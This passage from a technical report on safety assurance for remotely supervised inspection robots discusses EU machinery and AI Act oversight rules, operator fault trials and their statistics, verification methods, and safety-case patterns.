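The regulation describes this surveillance as "non permanent", which seems to conflict with the fifth condition, but the two are compatible if the device must stay on and the operator does not have to watch it all the time. The operator could then do other work until an alert sounds, provided the link and screen are working.

The machine must also perform its safety functions by itself, even when carrying out a remote order. It must work in an enclosed zone with protection around the edge, or detect nearby people, domestic animals and obstacles, or do both if the risk assessment requires it. It must therefore avoid collisions without relying on a remote operator, who usually cannot prevent them in time.

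The third condition is so narrow that an operator who steers with a joystick is no longer using the supervisory function. Under the regulation, this person is a driver, and a remote-controlled machine must stop automatically if the driver loses control or an expected signal does not arrive in time. A robot with variable autonomy would probably have to meet both sets of rules. It is less clear which rules would cover a new waypoint sent mid-mission, unless the waypoint is a safe position.

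The fourth condition sensibly requires a clear view before the operator starts the robot, but its wording also covers stopping it. Read literally, it would make the function block a remote stop after the video fails, when an operator might most want one. A developer could avoid this problem by making the robot stop by itself whenever it loses the video link.

Another rule requires designers to reduce operators' fatigue and stress, partly by "avoiding monitoring that requires lengthy concentration". A manufacturer would have trouble reconciling this with a design that depends on someone watching uneventful video for eight hours.

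### Which inspection robots the regulation covers

Article 2 lists exclusions, but none of them mentions inspection robots. The likely position is:

| Robot | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Robot in a nuclear store | Usually | The exclusion applies only if complying could undermine the site's nuclear safety |
| Lineside robot or robot dog in a depot | Probably | Neither is a means of transport on a rail network |
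| Robot that runs on rails | Unclear | The regulation excludes means of transport on rail networks, but this robot carries only instruments |
| Underwater robot | Unclear | The regulation excludes means of transport on water and seagoing vessels, but does not mention submersibles |

To rely on the nuclear exclusion, a manufacturer would have to explain how a particular requirement could make the nuclear installation less safe. A robot is not exempt just because it works in one.

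### Could an untethered underwater robot comply?

Suppose the regulation does cover the pier robot. This table applies its main rules during a dive:

| Rule | With a cable | With a sound link | With no link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete and accurate view | Possible | No, only short messages and occasional pictures | No |
| Alerts | Yes | Yes, if the message arrives | No |
| Stop and move-to-safety orders | Yes | Technically possible, after a delay | No |
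| Operator can see the working area | Through the robot's cameras, if the water is clear | Not through the robot's cameras | No |
| Function active throughout | Yes | Not when piles block the sound | No |
| Robot performs safety functions by itself | Possible | Possible | Possible |

On a plain reading, an untethered robot would not comply. Even with excellent sonar, tested abort rules and a good safe state, it would not be allowed to operate once the supervisory function became inactive.

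The manufacturer could make three arguments. The first is that the regulation does not cover the robot. The second is that a supervisory function is not "relevant" where no practical link exists, although this would remove the requirement for the robots that are hardest to reach. The third relies on a general principle in the same annex, that a manufacturer must come as close as possible to a requirement's objectives when the state of the art makes them impossible to meet. An inspector might reply that a cable would meet the objectives, so the manufacturer would need to show that a cable is more dangerous among the piles.

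Cameras fixed to the pier and wired to shore might help more than a legal argument, because the operator is allowed to see the area "indirectly". If the operator saw a diver enter the water, they could order the robots to stop by sending a sound message. This would work only if the water were fairly clear, someone kept the cameras clean, and sound messages reached every part of the pier.

### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

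Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. They should be able to understand its limits, notice when they are relying on it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and bring it to a safe stop.

An inspection robot will probably not have to meet Article 14 of the AI Act directly. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved machinery to a part of the Act where only a few articles apply. The European Commission must now add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028, according to the text reproduced in *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) concludes that the Machinery Regulation becomes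 the main framework for AI that performs a safety function in a machine.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation, including the supervisory function |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act rules for systems that are high-risk because of their use, including Article 14 |
| 2 August 2028 | AI Act rules for high-risk AI in other regulated products, and the equivalent new rules for machinery |

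The December 2027 date could matter to some inspection companies. FEDIL, Luxembourg's industry federation, says the date covers uses such as critical infrastructure, and lists human oversight among the postponed duties. AI that acts as a safety component in an electricity supply might therefore have to meet Article 14 even if the robot carrying it does not.

Whether AI is a safety component depends partly on its purpose. Software that stops a robot before it hits someone clearly is one, while software that looks for cracks is harder to classify. The European Union now excludes AI used only for convenience, automation or the non-safety aspects of quality control, but its definition still includes components whose failure endangers people or property, as a missed crack in a pier could.

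The Machinery Regulation is less useful for inspection findings, because its supervisory function concerns the machine's movement and position. A robot could therefore meet all five conditions even if nobody reviewed its photographs.

### Britain's goal-setting approach

British health and safety law requires dutyholders to reduce risks to as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) and lets them choose how. This general duty does not specify which orders an operator may send or how much the operator must see. Britain's product rules for machinery came from the 2006 directive and predate the EU's supervisory function.

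The difference could decide whether the pier robot project goes ahead. A British owner could argue that an approved plan, slow movement and an area closed to divers control the risk well enough without a continuous link. Under the Machinery Regulation, the manufacturer would first have to explain why the robot can lawfully operate without one.

Goal-setting regulation suits unusual robots better, but it makes it harder for a small company to know when it has done enough. *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants at the Manchester workshop wanted the amount of evidence to match the complexity of the robot's function, and wanted developers to follow designated standards where possible. The rail group said that a lack of standards complicates approval.

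A British developer could sensibly use the EU's five conditions as a checklist and give a reason for each one the robot does not meet. This would give a British inspector specific claims to question, though it would not make the robot compliant in the EU.

### The workshop's list of evidence

The workshop's participants listed the evidence about human interaction that they would expect in an assurance case. The examples in the second column are hypothetical:

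| Expected evidence | Example for the lineside robot |
|---|---|
| The robot behaves competently | Results from surveys, including some in which it lost its position |
| The developer applied the hierarchy of control | Reasons for using an automatic stop where a barrier would not fit |
| Measures address foreseeable misuse and robot misbehaviour | Trials in which an operator tries to restart the robot without checking the crossing |
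| Operators can intervene when needed | Measured times from the start of a fault to the stop |
| Documents explain how the robot makes decisions | A page telling track workers when it stops and restarts |
| The developer worked with the people affected | Records of what signallers asked for and what changed |
| Interfaces are well managed | New trials whenever the operator's screen changes |

In the last item, "interface management" could mean the operator's screen or the connections between parts of the system, so a developer should probably cover both.

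Abeywickrama and colleagues use the word "guarantees" for the fourth item. A developer can come close to guaranteeing that a stop command works whenever it reaches the brakes, but nobody can guarantee that a person will send it, so evidence about whether people do has to come from trials.

### Testing operators without warning

Suppose a railway wants to claim that the lineside robot's operators miss no more than 1 in 20 dangerous faults. A suitable test would create faults during ordinary long shifts, without telling the operators when:

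1. **Define a miss.** Before the trials, the team lists the faults and sets a deadline for each. A correct response after the deadline counts as a miss.
2. **Copy real conditions.** The usual operators work full shifts, including nights, with the usual screens and other duties.
3. **Vary the timing.** A shift contains one fault at a random time, or none. If every shift had a fault, operators would learn to wait for it.
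4. **Include faults that look normal.** For example, the picture freezes on an empty slope.
5. **Record what happens.** The team notes when the fault began and became visible, when the operator noticed it and acted, and where the robot stopped.
6. **Protect everyone.** The line is closed to trains, and a second person has a separate stop button.

Recording separately how long an operator takes to notice a problem and how long they take to respond shows the team what to fix. An operator who takes ten seconds to notice a frozen picture may need an alert. One who notices in two seconds but takes eight more to find the right button needs a better screen layout.

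The team should also count needless stops, because an operator who stops the robot every few minutes will catch most faults.

Operators should know that tests will take place and agree to them. Expecting a test may make operators more alert than they would be after two uneventful years, so the real miss rate could be higher than the measured one.

### What 60 trials prove

If an operator's true miss rate is p, the chance of no misses in 60 independent trials is (1 − p)⁶⁰. The highest miss rate that is still consistent with a perfect result, at 95% confidence, comes from setting that chance to 5%:

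(1 − p)⁶⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049

Sixty perfect trials therefore still allow a miss rate of about 5%. The limit changes with the number of trials and misses:

| Trials | Upper limit with no misses | Upper limit with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 14.9% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 7.7% |
| 150 | 2.0% | 3.1% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |

Sixty trials would be just enough to support the railway's claim if operators missed nothing, but a single miss would make them insufficient. Even good operators, with a true miss rate of 1 in 100, would have a 45% chance of at least one miss in 60 trials. The railway should decide in advance what it will do after a miss, because continuing to run trials until the figures look good would make the confidence level meaningless.

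With one fault per shift, 60 trials take at least 60 shifts. The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. Sixty trials on two people mostly measure those two people's habits. Ten operators with six trials each would be better, although the six results from each person would still be related.

In the earlier invented example of ten dangerous encounters a year, a 5% miss rate would leave one unprotected every two years if the operator were the only protection. To check for the shared-camera problem, the team could smear mud on the lens and see whether the operator notices the poor picture while the stop cannot detect anything. The trials also cover only faults that somebody thought of, but one of the main reasons to have an operator is to watch for unforeseen ones.

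### Combining proof, simulation and physical tests

Human trials are slow, so a developer needs other ways to check the machine's part of an intervention. *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams* (Webster and colleagues, 2020) combines formal proof, simulation and physical experiments to check a robot that helps a person assemble a table. Before the robot lets go of a table leg, the person's gaze, hand position and grip have to be right. According to Farrell and colleagues, the researchers used results from one method to improve the models or requirements in the others.

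The same approach would suit a rule that the lineside robot must never restart after an emergency stop without the operator's approval:

| Method | What it adds | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | Checks every sequence of events in a model of the software | A difference between the model and the robot |
| Simulation | Runs thousands of cases with different slopes, speeds and delays | Effects that nobody simulated, such as a sticking brake |
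| Physical tests | Show what the real robot does | Rare combinations of events |

Suppose the proof tool finds a sequence in which the radio link drops just after a stop, the software restarts, and the robot loses the record that it was waiting for approval. The team reproduces the sequence in simulation to see how far the robot would move, then tries it on the real robot at low speed. If the physical test shows that the software takes six seconds to restart, rather than the two seconds set in the model, the team corrects the model and runs the proof again.

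The methods support each other only if people investigate disagreements between their results. Farrell and colleagues describe another case, in which engineers checked a robotic arm designed to grasp space debris. Some requirements appeared to hold in simulation, but hardware tests revealed limits the simulation had not shown.

A formal proof can also show that a robot meets a questionable requirement. In *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, the nuclear patrol robot ignores operator inputs in its Caution and Emergency Retrieval modes to prevent unsafe overrides. In Emergency Retrieval, it halts until someone recovers it. Ignoring inputs protects the robot from a careless operator, but it could also leave the robot beside the radiation source that triggered the mode, even if the operator knows a safe way out.

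This design seems hard to reconcile with the workshop's demand that operators be able to intervene. It may also conflict with the Machinery Regulation, under which the supervisory function should let an operator move a machine to safety. As a compromise, the robot could always accept a stop command and, in an emergency, accept only one other command, to retreat slowly along the route it came by. The developer could then prove that it accepts nothing else.

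### Reusable safety-case patterns

A safety case has to connect all this evidence to a claim. Many engineers draw the connections in Goal Structuring Notation, a type of diagram Kelly developed in 1998. *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots* (Yan, Foster and colleagues, 2026) explains that the diagram starts with a goal, such as "the control system is acceptably safe to operate". A strategy divides the goal into smaller ones, for example one for each hazard, until evidence can support each directly. The diagram also states the context, assumptions and reasons for particular steps.

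A safety-case pattern is an argument of this kind with blanks for the details of a particular robot. The Manchester researchers are developing patterns for inspection robots, modelled on the reusable designs that programmers share. Here is an invented pattern for an operator's intervention:

**Goal:** an operator will stop [robot] before [harm] in [area].

| Smaller goal | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The danger is visible on the screen from at least [distance] | Camera tests in the worst permitted conditions |
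| The operator notices and acts within [time] | Unannounced fault trials |
| The robot receives the command and stops within [distance] | Link and braking measurements |
| If the link fails, the robot reaches [safe state] | Proof, simulation and physical tests |

**Assumptions:** the operator supervises no more than [number] robots and works no longer than [hours].

A developer could fill in every blank for the lineside robot. For the pier robot, no evidence is possible for the first three smaller goals during a dive, so the developer would discover early that the argument needs a different basis.

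Abeywickrama and colleagues expect reusable cases to save time, improve coverage and make approvals easier. These benefits are plausible, but the workshop did not measure them. A pattern can make a weak argument look complete. For example, if a developer copies the assumption that a fence keeps people out, and the new site has no fence, the diagram will not reveal the mistake.

Software can keep part of a safety case up to date. The method from Yan and colleagues turns structured requirements into statements that proof tools can check, runs the tools and inserts the results as evidence. Their examples include a safety monitor for an underwater vehicle. If only the software changes, the update can be fully automatic, but a person has to rewrite any requirement that changes. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* also proposes reopening a claim if confidence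 in it falls below a threshold while the robot is in service. So far, only the design stage of that proposal has been implemented.

This idea would also be useful for evidence about human operators. A railway could continue to inject a fault every month and reopen its claim about them if they miss one. Although no tool can rerun 60 shifts overnight, a new screen layout should also reopen the claim.

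### What engineers have not solved

The June 2026 report by Farrell and colleagues lists several problems that affect any safety case for an autonomous robot, including how to combine different kinds of evidence. A proof may cover every run of a model, while trials only put an upper limit on a miss rate. No accepted calculation combines the two into one figure for confidence in the robot. It can even be hard to tell whether two methods checked the same property. In Safe-ROS, for example, the proof covered zero-speed commands, not whether the wheels had stopped.

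It is also unclear how many tests are enough. The statistics above give the number for one type of event under fixed conditions, but an outdoor robot faces changing combinations of weather, light, people and faults. Engineers can analyse a neural network by itself, but they have not worked out how to turn the results into a guarantee about the whole robot.

Developers' evidence may no longer be valid if a robot operates outside the conditions they assumed. Farrell and colleagues recommend designs that let engineers recheck only the parts affected by a change. A new battery, for example, might require repeating only the endurance tests. If a railway gives each operator a second robot to watch, the robot's proofs and brake tests remain valid, but the operator trials have to start again.
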